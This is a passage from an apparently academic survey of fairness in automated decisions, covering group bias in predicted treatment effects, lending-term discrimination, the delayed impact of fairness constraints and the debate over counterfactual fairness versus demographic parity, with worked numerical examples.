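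Madras and colleagues discuss a policing example with the same structure. Police data record drug arrests, not drug crimes, and police can only make arrests where they are present. Sending officers to a neighbourhood therefore raises the number of recorded arrests, whatever happens to actual crime. Those arrests then enter the data used for the next round of decisions.

Random assignment doesn't correct faulty outcome records, because it only balances the people in a trial. The model's accuracy won't reveal the problem either, since it is measured against the same records. An auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as a health examination or a survey, for at least a sample of each group.

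### When predicted effects average to the wrong number

Even with a randomised trial and a well-measured outcome, a model's predictions can be too high or too low across a whole group. Persson and colleagues call this group bias and define it, for group g, as

b_g = (average predicted effect in the group) − (true average effect in the group)

Estimation errors can fall more heavily on some groups partly because training minimises error over the whole sample, and a group that makes up 5% of the sample has little influence on the total. Errors in different groups can also cancel out in the overall average, even though each group's estimate is still wrong. In a simulation with groups of 150 and 100 people, several standard methods, including causal forests, gave wrong estimates of the groups' average effects even when group membership was an input. The size and direction of the error varied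 by method.

Deleting the protected attribute can also produce group bias, and more data won't fix it. Suppose that among people with identical recorded features, 80% belong to one group and gain 5 points from a course, while 20% belong to another and gain 15. Without the protected attribute, the best possible estimate for all of them is 7 points, which is 2 too high for the first group and 8 too low for the second. Treatment parity, which rules out the protected attribute as an input, can therefore hide that a minority would gain more.

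Companies that measure effects as ratios face a different problem. Suppose a treatment raises one customer's chance of buying from 10% to 20% and leaves another's at 50%. The two ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. But among 100 customers of each kind, purchases rise only from 60 to 70, a ratio of 1.17. To get the right answer, an analyst must weight each ratio by the customer's chance of buying without the treatment. The unweighted average is too low if the people with the highest starting chances also have the highest ratios, although Persson and colleagues state that it can only be too high.

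### Testing for group bias and correcting it

In a randomised trial, subtracting the mean outcome of a group's untreated members from that of its treated members gives a direct estimate of the group's average effect. The test compares this estimate with the model's average predicted effect for the group. A difference of more than about twice its standard error counts as a bias.

The test is least able to detect errors in small groups, where the errors are likely to be largest. Suppose a model predicts an average effect of 0.05 for a group whose true effect is 0.15. With 1,600 members in the trial, the standard error is about 0.025, so the difference of 0.10 is typically four standard errors and the test will almost certainly detect it. With 100 members, the standard error is about 0.10, so the same difference is typically one standard error and the test will usually miss it.

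The obvious correction is to subtract the estimated bias from every prediction in the group. For a small group this can add more noise than it removes bias, so Persson and colleagues subtract only a fraction γ of it. The fraction that minimises the expected squared error is

γ = b²/(b² + σ²)

where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. In practice, an analyst has to estimate both. In the example, γ is 0.94 for the group of 1,600 and 0.5 for the group of 100. The correction halves the small group's expected squared error compared with either no correction or a full one, but on average it also leaves half of the bias in place. A simpler variant corrects in full if the test finds a bias and otherwise does nothing, which would usually leave the small group with all of it.

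The researchers applied the method to an experiment on the travel site Booking.com in early 2020. The company offered an undisclosed free benefit to randomly chosen visitors until the groups with and without the offer each had 18.5 million observations. An existing model had predicted the offer's effect on bookings from eight features of visitors' behaviour on the site. The researchers grouped visitors by country of origin, which gave more than 50 groups with at least 10,000 observations each.

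The predicted effects varied much less between countries than the experimental effects did, as one would expect if the model had pulled them towards the average. Five countries supplied over three-quarters of the data, and their estimated biases were all within one standard deviation of the countries' experimental effects, in either direction. Among the smallest countries, the biases ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Every correction cut the largest overestimate to just above one standard deviation. Subtracting the whole estimated bias also made the largest underestimate worse by nearly one standard deviation, but the partial corrections did not.

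Some of the spread among small countries must be chance, because their experimental figures are also the noisiest. With more than 50 countries, a few would fail the test at the usual 5% level even if the model had no group bias. For confidentiality, the paper gives the biases only in standard deviations, so outsiders can't tell how many bookings they represent. Country of origin isn't a protected attribute under the Dutch equal-treatment law that the paper cites, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which attribute defines the groups.

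### Correct averages can lead to worse decisions

Correcting a group's average prediction doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Suppose half of a group would gain 0.04 from a treatment and the other half 0.30, and a model predicts 0.04 and 0.20. The average prediction is 0.05 too low, but if the organisation treats people whose predicted gain is above 0.06, it already makes the right decision for everybody. Adding 0.05 to each prediction corrects the average but raises the first half's prediction to 0.09, so the organisation treats them even though their actual gain is below the cut-off.

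Persson and colleagues looked for this loss in 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown adverts to randomly chosen users. They sorted users into five equal groups by how likely they were to buy without an advert, so the results don't directly concern protected groups. They assumed a purchase brings in 1 and an advert costs 0.005, so an advert is worth showing if it multiplies the chance of a purchase by more than 1.005.

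Subtracting the full estimated bias reduced profit the most. Correcting only the groups in which the test found a bias caused no statistically significant loss. Two versions of the partial correction made similar adjustments, but only one caused a significant loss. The losses came mainly from users near the cut-off, for whom a small shift could reverse the treatment decision.

Subtracting a group's bias is equivalent to giving the group its own cut-off, so the correction requires knowing A when the decision is made and gives up treatment parity. It doesn't change the ranking within a group, so if each group has a fixed number of places, the same people get them with or without the correction. This kind of bias matters when members of different groups compete for the same places.

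### Good allocations from coarse estimates

Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) prove in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* that allocating treatment well usually doesn't require accurate estimates for everyone, which matters for small groups because their effects are hard to estimate. They consider M units, such as schools or age brackets, and a budget to treat K of them. Each unit has an average effect between 0 and 1. Estimating all M effects to within ε takes a number of observations proportional to M/ε². Finding K units whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best possible total takes a number proportional to only M/ε, as long as the effects aren't too bunched together. For 30 units and an ε of 0.05, these expressions equal 12,000 and 600, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor.

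The saving comes from estimating each effect only to within an error ρ proportional to √ε. Every unit whose true effect is more than 2ρ above the cut-off still gets a place, and no unit more than 2ρ below it does, so mistakes happen only in the band between. The number of units in that band is proportional to ρ, and so is the largest possible loss from any one mistake. The total loss is therefore proportional to ρ², and so to ε.

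The argument fails when effects are bunched together, because too many units may fall inside the band. If half the units have an effect slightly below 1/2 and half slightly above, coarse estimates can't separate them. Even then, choosing at random loses only about 4ε of the total, since the units are nearly interchangeable.

Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method on five trials, including ones on class sizes in Tennessee, grants to very poor households in India and job training in the United States. They treated the full trial's estimates as the truth, drew simulated samples from them and tried every possible budget. On average, fewer than 5% of budgets missed the target, and one extra place was enough to fix every miss. The tests may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The method relies on effects being spread out, and a unit could contain as few as three treated and three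 untreated people, so chance alone spreads out the estimates for such small units. The researchers also rescaled the effects to run from 0 to 1. If real effects span only a tenth of that range, the same relative precision requires about 100 times as many observations.

The guarantee covers the total benefit, and a simple example can test whether it also protects particular groups. Say there are 50 places for 100 job centres, whose effects are 0.01, 0.02, up to 1.00. The best allocation serves every centre from 0.51 upwards, for a total of 37.75. Five of these centres, with effects of 0.51 to 0.55, serve mainly one minority. If the model underestimates each of their effects by 0.05 and overestimates those of the five centres just below the cut-off by the same amount, the five minority centres lose their places to the other five.

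The total falls by 0.25, or 0.7%, but the minority's centres lose every place they should have had. Errors of 0.05 are within the method's limit, which is about 0.07 in this case when ε is 0.05. The 5% tolerance alone is even looser, because a group with 13 centres just above the cut-off could lose all 13 places and the total would fall by only 4.5%.

The errors described above tend to go in the same direction across centres, which would rarely happen if they were independent. Regularisation, selective caseworkers and incomplete records can each push the estimates for a whole group the same way. The theorem also assumes that every unit's estimate is equally accurate, but estimates for small groups are often less accurate.

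To make the guarantee hold for each group, an organisation can fix each group's number of places in advance and run the method separately within each group. The total number of observations would still be roughly proportional to M/ε, but the organisation would have to collect enough of them from every unit in the smallest group. It would also have to decide how many places each group should get without relying on estimates that may be biased between groups.

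## How past decisions shape the data and future gaps

An organisation's records partly reflect its own past behaviour. A lender that gives one group harsher terms will record more defaults in that group, and a model fitted to the records may attribute those defaults to the borrowers rather than to the terms. Decisions can also change future gaps between groups, because people who get a loan or a place on a course may be better or worse qualified the next time they apply.

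### When loan terms cause defaults

Suppose two groups of borrowers are equally reliable. In each group, 10% would default on a loan with easy terms and 20% on a loan with harsh terms. The lender gives harsh terms to 20% of one group and 80% of the other, so their default rates are 12% and 18%. A risk model that can infer group membership from other features will rate the second group as 50% riskier. Removing the loan terms from the model's inputs doesn't help, because the terms have already affected the recorded outcomes.

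In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues (2026) treat loan terms, such as the amount and duration, as decisions by the lender, whereas many fairness studies treat them as features of the borrower. Their causal graph covers approved borrowers. The protected attribute A may affect the borrower's other features X, such as income. A and X may both affect the loan terms L, and all three may affect the outcome Y.

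The researchers compare each borrower's actual terms with two hypothetical sets:

- **Total disparity** uses the terms the borrower would have had with a different A, after adjusting X for the change.
- **Direct disparity** uses the terms the borrower would have had with a different A but the same X.

They then estimate whether the outcome would have changed if the borrower had received the hypothetical terms, with A and X kept at their actual values.

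These estimates use the three-step counterfactual method described earlier. A causal normalising flow, an invertible neural network, converts each record into background terms and back. It requires the causal order of A, X, L and Y, but not how the features within X affect one another. The method assumes no hidden confounding, which would arise if loan officers gave harsh loan terms to people they had unrecorded reasons to distrust. Lenders can test the estimates by varying the loan terms for a small random sample of borrowers.

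The researchers applied the method to four data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. The paper's 2025 version lists 166,637 mortgage records from New York and 399,354 from Texas, both from 2017, where the outcome is whether the applicant accepted the approved loan. In the other two, Home Credit (98,859 loans) and German Credit (1,000 loans), the outcome is repayment. The table gives the median change in loan amount if women had received the terms they would have had as men.

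| Data | Total disparity | Direct disparity | Total disparity among loans granted under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | +$30,000 | +$7,000 | +$28,000 |
| Texas mortgages | +$19,000 | +$3,000 | +$21,000 |
| Home Credit (rupees) | +7,834 | −797 | +8,607 |
| German Credit (marks) | +272 | +133 | +190 |

The last column covers only people whom a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds would have approved for a loan. Large disparities remain because equalized odds constrains who gets a loan but not the terms of the loan.

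The risk of default does little to justify women's smaller loans. Only 0.25% of the women who repaid in the Home Credit data, and 2.7% in the German Credit data, would have defaulted if they had received men's loan terms. Men's larger loans may have harmed some of them. Of the men who defaulted, 2.5% in Home Credit and 12.3% in German Credit would have repaid if they had received women's terms. The 12.3% figure is imprecise because it would represent only nine of 73 men.

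To correct the data, Majumdar and colleagues replaced men's terms with those they would have had as women, and estimated the resulting outcomes.

| Measure | Home Credit before (rupees) | Home Credit after | German Credit before (marks) | German Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's loss measure, men | 576,590 | 568,157 | 1,164 | 940 |
| Expected interest, men | 422,114 | 391,111 | 496 | 394 |
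| Expected interest, women | 290,209 | 290,209 | 312 | 312 |

The gap in expected interest between men and women shrinks by about 24% in Home Credit and 55% in German Credit. The researchers conclude that the correction benefits both lenders and borrowers, but their formulas give lower losses and lower interest whenever loans are smaller. A man who needed the full amount could be worse off. Women's terms stay the same, so women who wanted larger loans gain nothing. Applicants also influence how much they borrow, so some of the original disparity may reflect what they asked for.

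The same model can produce a risk score that doesn't depend on the terms each group received, by averaging a person's estimated risk over one common mix of terms. In the example of the two equally reliable groups, using the first group's mix gives a risk of 12% for both. In the real data, applying women's mix to men lowered men's estimated risk, especially in German Credit.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

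These data sets contain no outcomes for people the lender refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem. As a result, the lender rarely finds out when a refusal was a mistake, although it can find out when an approval was.

A model can wrongly exclude a small group by chance, as in the earlier example of a course tested on few people from one group. If a lender makes that mistake and refuses everyone in the group, it collects no new records that could correct the mistake. Overestimating how well a group will repay is easier to correct, because the lender keeps approving loans and sees the defaults. Mistakes that exclude people therefore tend to last longer.

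Lenders could approve a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off to learn whether they repay. Choosing at random is harder to defend in other settings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mentions the ethical objection to deciding bail with a coin flip.

Selection can also distort comparisons among people who were approved. If a lender held women to a higher standard, the women in its records would be more reliable than women applicants in general. An audit of loan terms would miss that discrimination because the audit starts after the approval decision. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their data also leave out any discrimination that occurs while the lender and applicant agree on terms.

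### How a gap can grow from one round to the next

Suppose a training programme has 100 places a year and raises each participant's skill score by 10 points. Nobody else's score changes. There are two groups of 100 people. In one group, 60 people start with 60 points and 40 start with 40 points. In the other, 40 people start with 60 points and 60 start with 40. The average scores are 52 and 48, a gap of 4 points.

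| Who gets the places | Gap at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people with the highest scores | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The 50 highest scorers in each group | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The 100 people with the lowest scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Choosing the highest scorers doubles the gap in two rounds, even though it applies the same cut-off to everyone. The people who got places in the first round have 70 points by the second, so they get the places again. Demographic parity keeps the gap from growing but doesn't close it. All three rules add the same total number of points, so in this example closing the gap doesn't reduce the total gain.

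*Making Decisions That Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) was one of two early papers that drew attention to such effects. It used the example of getting more students in New York City's public schools to take college entrance exams. The paper distinguished discrimination in a prediction, which an organisation fully controls, from discrimination in a decision's real-world impact, which the organisation does not fully control.

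Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that fairness constraints can harm the group they are meant to protect. In their lending model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while refusal has no effect on average. The average change in a group's score is

Σ (share of the group with score x) × (chance of a loan at x) × (expected change from a loan at x)

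where the sum runs over all scores.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan raises the person's expected score only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of five-sixths. A lender that maximises profit therefore refuses people whose chances fall between two-thirds and five-sixths, even though loans would raise their scores on average. Relaxing the standard for a disadvantaged group at first increases the group's average gain. Once the lender approves people with less than a two-thirds chance, each additional loan reduces that gain, and the group's average score can end up lower than before.

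Demographic parity can help or harm the disadvantaged group. It is more likely to cause too many approvals when that group is small, because the lender loses less by approving too many people in a small group than by turning away profitable customers in a large one. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, can also help or harm. It sometimes gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would. Liu and colleagues also found that constraints are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the group's scores, because the lender then starts out making too few loans to that group.

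Their model requires knowing how a loan affects credit scores, but not how race or sex affects anything. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead relies on data that include a measure of delayed impact for each person, and trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible while meeting limits on that impact. Decisions can also change who applies. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model in which a group's future number of customers depends on how many current customers stay and how many new ones arrive.

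### Splitting up the long-run gap

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) study decisions made over many rounds. They add up the improvement in qualifications that each group can expect over all rounds and call a decision rule fair in the long term if the average total is the same in both groups.

Let V be a group's average total gain under the rule. Let V_none be its gain if nobody ever received the treatment. The researchers also define a mixed case, V_mix, in which people move between qualification levels as they would under the actual rule, but only the gain they would have made without treatment counts in each round. Then

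V = (V − V_mix) + (V_mix − V_none) + V_none

A group's gain is the sum of the direct effect of decisions, their delayed effect, and the change that would have happened anyway. The gap in gains between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts.

In the training example, people gain nothing without a place, so only the direct part matters. Giving places to the highest scorers adds 12 points to the first group's average over two rounds and 8 to the second's, a direct difference of 4. Suppose anyone who starts a round with at least 70 points gains an extra 5 points that round, with or without a place. After the first round, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have reached 70. In the second round, this adds 3 points to the first group's average and 2 to the second's. The extra difference of 1 point is a delayed effect of the first round's decisions.

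The direct part depends on each person's chance of treatment multiplied by their benefit from it. Benefit fairness requires that people with equal benefit be treated at equal rates. This makes the direct parts equal if the two groups have the same distribution of benefits across the rounds. Lear and Zhang describe benefit fairness as incompatible with removing the direct gap when the distributions differ.

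That claim is slightly too strong. Suppose people with 60 points would gain 10 from the course and people with 40 points would gain only 5. Giving all the places to those with 60 points satisfies benefit fairness, but one group's average rises by 6 points and the other's by 4. Giving places to a third of the people with 60 points and two-thirds of those with 40, at the same rates in both groups, also satisfies benefit fairness and raises both averages by 3.3 points. But the total gain falls from 1,000 points to 667. The conflict becomes hard to avoid when an organisation also wants the largest total gain from its places.

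The researchers tested their approach in simulated lending. Each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one level, and each default lowers it by one. Scores can also drift up or down for reasons unrelated to loans. In two settings, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores. In a third, both groups start equal, but the disadvantaged group's scores are more likely to drift down. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to find profitable rules that keep the gap in gains small. One version also penalised departures from benefit fairness.

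Both versions produced smaller gaps in gains than a profit-only method and two earlier fairness methods in all three settings. The researchers call this unsurprising because only their methods were trained to reduce that gap. Without the benefit-fairness penalty, profits were fairly close to the other methods' profits. Adding the penalty tended to reduce profit, and it narrowed the gap in the first setting but made little difference in the other two. Training changed the direct part of the gap more than the delayed part, so the effects of earlier decisions were harder to remove.

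The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measure progress. They subtract the cube of the old score from the cube of the new one, so moving from level 1 to level 2 counts as 7 and from level 5 to level 6 as 91. They argue that this is justified because progress is harder at higher levels. A lender more concerned with getting people out of the lowest levels would need a different measure, and might reach a different rule.

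### When a fairer rule also helps the lender

A lender may accept lower profits now to treat a disadvantaged group better, and recover the lost profit later. An applicant at the break-even point brings no expected profit today, but if they repay, their higher score makes them a profitable customer next time. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants, based on US credit-score data for Black and white consumers. As in the lending example above, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A refusal lowered the score by 50 points. The researchers compared rules that gave different weights, from 0 to 1, to reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group.

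| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were Pareto dominated after one round | Black applicants' cut-off at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. For each weight in the dominated range, some fairer rule was better for either the lender or the worse-off group and no worse for the other. The cut-off for white applicants didn't change. The result covers only one round of score changes, and the law may forbid lenders from using different cut-offs by race.

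The advantage disappeared when the researchers measured fairness by the difference between the groups' refusal rates. With 75 points for repayment, the lender then did best by giving fairness no weight. Reducing the difference also meant refusing more white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and the lost business outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants.

A lender's results can also improve because borrowers are doing worse. In another simulation, repayment never raised scores and a default lowered them by 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness increased lending to Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying in future fell. But the lending rule became more accurate, because it correctly refused many of the people whose scores had dropped. An auditor who tracked only accuracy and refusal rates would have seen both improve.

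## Counterfactual fairness

Group refusal rates can't show whether a particular applicant was refused because of their race or sex. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a criterion that applies to individuals. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different and the features it affects had changed accordingly.

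Let Ŷ be a prediction of the outcome Y, and let Ŷ_{A←a'} be the prediction the person would get if their attribute were a'. The criterion is

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a' that the attribute can take. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because both probabilities describe the same person, whose actual features are x and whose actual attribute is a. The definition uses probabilities because x and a may not reveal the person's background terms exactly. For a decision, D takes the place of Ŷ.

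A weaker requirement would be that changing everyone's protected attribute leaves the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues object that a rule could meet this requirement and still treat half of a group much worse because of the attribute and the other half much better.

Counterfactual fairness also doesn't require a college to treat applicants with the same features alike. In the earlier test-score example, T = 70 − 8A + U. An applicant with A = 1 and a score of 68 has a background term U of 6, while an applicant with A = 0 and the same score has a U of −2. Counterfactual fairness compares the first applicant not with the second but with a version of themselves with A = 0, who would have scored 76.

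### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

A variable is a descendant of the protected attribute A if arrows in the causal graph lead to it from A, directly or through other variables. Changing A doesn't change its non-descendants, so a prediction that uses only non-descendants can't change either. Background terms such as U are non-descendants, so a counterfactually fair prediction may be possible even if A affects every recorded feature.

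Suppose the college wants to predict each applicant's first-year mark, and that A lowers marks as well as test scores:

Y = 60 + 0.5U − 4A + chance

If U averages zero and 20% of applicants have A = 1, the best prediction from U alone is 59.2 + 0.5U. The applicant with A = 1 and a score of 68 has U = 6, so their predicted mark is 62.2. With A = 0 they would have scored 76, but U and the prediction would be the same. The other applicant with a score of 68 has U = −2 and a predicted mark of 58.2.

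The college needs to know A to make these predictions, because it calculates U as T − 70 + 8A. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require an organisation to give up treatment parity. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone, it overcharges members of that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race subtracts the effect of race on colour, and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

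Adding the attribute works there because race has no effect on accidents. But in the college example, an ordinary regression on T and A would predict 60 + 0.5U − 4A, which lowers the prediction for applicants with A = 1. Even a perfect prediction can fail the criterion. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to default on loans, a lender that predicts every default correctly passes the effects of that prejudice on to borrowers.

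Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption for building a fair prediction:

1. Use only recorded features that A doesn't affect. This requires knowing which features those are, and often few or none remain.
2. Assume that unrecorded causes, such as knowledge, help to produce the recorded features, and estimate their likely values for each person from X and A.
3. Assume an exact equation for each feature, with an error term for everything the equation leaves out, and predict from the error terms. The college example is of this kind.

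Each level extracts more information from the features than the one before, but also depends more heavily on assumptions that data can't fully check.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier college grades and law-school entrance exam scores, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest. They judged that race and sex affect both earlier grades and exam scores, which ruled out the first level.

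At the second level, they assumed that a student's unrecorded "knowledge" affects all three academic measures, and they predicted first-year grades from estimates of that knowledge. At the third level, they subtracted the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score that race and sex predict, and made the predictions from what was left. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

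| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Attribute-blind | Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, second level | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, third level | Grades and exam score after subtraction | 0.918 |

To see how unfair the first two models were, the researchers used the fitted knowledge model to simulate students, once with their actual race and sex and once with altered ones. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the attribute-blind model's. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions because sex had only weak effects on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. These simulations rely on the knowledge model being correct, so they can't show whether it describes real students.

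These grades are hard to predict by any method, so even the fair models' slightly larger errors can mean a sizeable loss of predictive power. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used data on 20,412 students from the same survey. Giving every student the same prediction produced an error of 0.940, compared with 0.883 for a full model and 0.904 for a fair model, which was a version of the knowledge model. The fair model therefore lost more than a third of the full model's improvement over the uniform prediction.

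### The unavoidable loss of accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the smallest possible loss. They assume that U is independent of A, and that X and A together determine U exactly. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is then a weighted average:

Ŷ = P(A = a) · f(x, a) + P(A = a') · f(x', a')

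Here f is the most accurate prediction without any fairness constraint, and x' is what the person's features would have been if the attribute had been a'. For the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 68, the unconstrained prediction is 59. With A = 0 and a score of 76, it would be 63. The weighted average is 0.2 × 59 + 0.8 × 63 = 62.2, the same as the prediction from U.

Compared with f, this prediction increases the mean squared error by

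Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

In the college example, A has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and lowers marks by 4, so mean squared error increases by 0.16 × 4² = 2.56. Predictions are 3.2 marks too high for applicants with A = 1 and 0.8 too low for everyone else. The increase is zero if A has no effect on the outcome once U is known, as with the car insurer. For yes-or-no outcomes, the increase in expected log loss equals the extra information that A gives about Y when U is already known.

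No other counterfactually fair method can do better under the same assumptions. If the estimated counterfactual features are wrong by at most ε, and the predictor f changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the predictions for a person and their counterfactual differ by at most Lε on average. For example, if f rises by half a mark per test point and the counterfactual scores are off by up to 2 points, the two predictions differ by at most 1 mark on average.

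Counterfactual fairness does not require accurate predictions. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), a co-author of the 2017 paper, points out that a coin flip satisfies the criterion, and that under some causal models only a lottery does. Silva also warns that the obstacles that lowered some applicants' test scores may persist in college, so students admitted on an adjusted prediction may be more likely to fail. Silva suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and making institutions share the burden of failure, for instance by helping students transfer to a programme that suits them better.

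### Does the criterion reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal framework adds little. They first claim that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, because if U is independent of A and a prediction depends only on U, the predictions have the same distribution in every group.

Their second claim is that anyone can turn a prediction that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. The analyst defines U as the existing prediction and then uses U as the new prediction. Because the existing prediction is independent of A, U is too, and changing A has no effect on it.

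Rosenblatt and Witter compared six methods on the law-school data. Two simply adjusted the grades, one by standardising each student's grade within their group and the other by giving each student the grade at the same rank in the whole population as they held in their own group. The p-value in the table comes from a test of whether predictions differ between four groups defined by race and sex. A value near zero means chance is very unlikely to explain the differences.

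| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | Near 0 |
| Attribute-blind | 0.933 | Near 0 |
| Fair, second level (knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Fair, third level (subtraction) | 0.908 | Near 0 |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple adjustments were more accurate than the knowledge model. The knowledge model's error was close to the error Tian and colleagues found when everyone was given the same prediction. The simple adjustments also kept students in the same order within each group, while the fair models changed the order. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair method should preserve this order because people are more likely to trust a method that does.

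The third-level model failed the parity test even though its predictions are counterfactually fair according to its own equations. If those equations were right, the error terms would be independent of race and sex, and parity would follow. The failure is evidence that the equations are wrong for these students. A parity test can therefore be a useful check on a causal model, although passing it doesn't show that the model is right.

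Silva accepts the first claim for a special type of causal model but rejects the second. Whether a rule is counterfactually fair depends on how the test scores actually arise, and calling an existing prediction U doesn't make it a cause of anyone's score.

Silva's counterexample gives each person two potential scores, one for each value of A. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. An analyst uses each person's actual score, standardised within their group, as the prediction, so the predictions satisfy parity. Someone with A = 0 who scores one standard deviation above their group's average would, with A = 1, score on average only ρ standard deviations above the A = 1 group's average. The rule is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, changing A to 1 would halve this person's expected prediction, and their actual prediction would be uncertain. Only one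 of a person's two scores can ever be observed, so no experiment can measure ρ.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that a university could meet demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced fewer barriers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are strong candidates. Strong men score 75 and weak men 65. Half of the strong women and half of the weak women faced a barrier that cost them 16 points. The university admits the top-scoring half of each sex.

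| 25 women in each row | Score | Admitted | Score as men | Admitted as men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, no barrier | 75 | Yes | 75 | Yes |
| Weak, no barrier | 65 | Yes | 65 | No |
| Strong, barrier | 59 | No | 75 | Yes |
| Weak, barrier | 49 | No | 65 | No |

The university satisfies demographic parity by admitting 50 men and 50 women. But half of the women would have received a different decision if they had been men, which violates counterfactual fairness. Admitting all the strong candidates instead would satisfy both criteria.

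The same scores could also arise if being a woman never changes anyone's rank, and the four quarters of women, from strongest to weakest, lose 0, 10, 6 and 16 points. The women who scored 65 would then have scored 75 as men, and those who scored 59 would have scored 65. Under this explanation, the university's original rule is counterfactually fair. Both explanations produce identical records, so parity in those records can't show whether the rule is counterfactually fair.

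### When parity does follow

Counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity if the prediction uses only background terms that are independent of A, and if X and A determine those terms exactly. The college example and Zhou and colleagues' theorem assume both conditions. Without them, parity can fail in several ways.

Counterfactually fair predictions can still differ across groups. One reason is that the prediction may use confounders. Nationality doesn't cause age, so a counterfactually fair prediction may depend on age. If it does, and foreign applicants are younger on average, the predictions will differ between foreigners and citizens. Silva gives a graph of this kind as an example of counterfactual fairness without parity.

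The people in the data may also not be typical of their groups. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) give the example of law-school applicants with a severe disability. Someone who earns good grades and applies despite the disability is probably exceptional, so U is higher on average among disabled applicants. Fawkes and colleagues worry that a counterfactually fair model would treat such a person as an average applicant. Silva replies that the right causal model would rate this person above a non-disabled applicant with the same score.

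That model is hard to find. Suppose the disability lowers scores by 8 points, but U is 5 points higher on average among disabled applicants. The average scores then differ by only 3 points. A college that mistook this difference for the effect of the disability would credit each disabled applicant with 3 points instead of 8.

Parity can also fail when the features don't determine U exactly. For example, a test might measure U perfectly in one group and give no information about it in another. The college's estimates of U would then vary widely in the first group and equal the average for everyone in the second. If the cut-off were above the average, nobody from the second group would get in, even though U has the same distribution in both groups.

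*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) finds a weaker connection. In its model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of a latent variable. Chance disturbances, such as a noisy neighbour on homework night, may differ in the counterfactual. The link to parity lets analysts use existing methods for achieving it, but they first need a causal model to identify which people to compare.

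Silva therefore has the stronger case. The two criteria can coincide, but showing this requires the same kind of causal assumptions that Rosenblatt and Witter hoped to avoid.

### What later methods assume

Zhou and colleagues' method works with any existing predictor but needs a way to compute counterfactual features. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train neural networks to learn how the features that A affects would be distributed if A had a different value. They then penalise a predictor when its predictions differ between the actual and counterfactual features, and prove that the method works under their assumptions.

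Tian and colleagues replace the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome with an auxiliary variable, an unrecorded cause of both. A setting controls how much the model favours fairness over accuracy. In a synthetic version of the law-school data, raising this setting from 1 to 2 increased the error from 0.875 to 0.909 and reduced a measure of the distance between actual and counterfactual predictions from 3.9 to 2.8.

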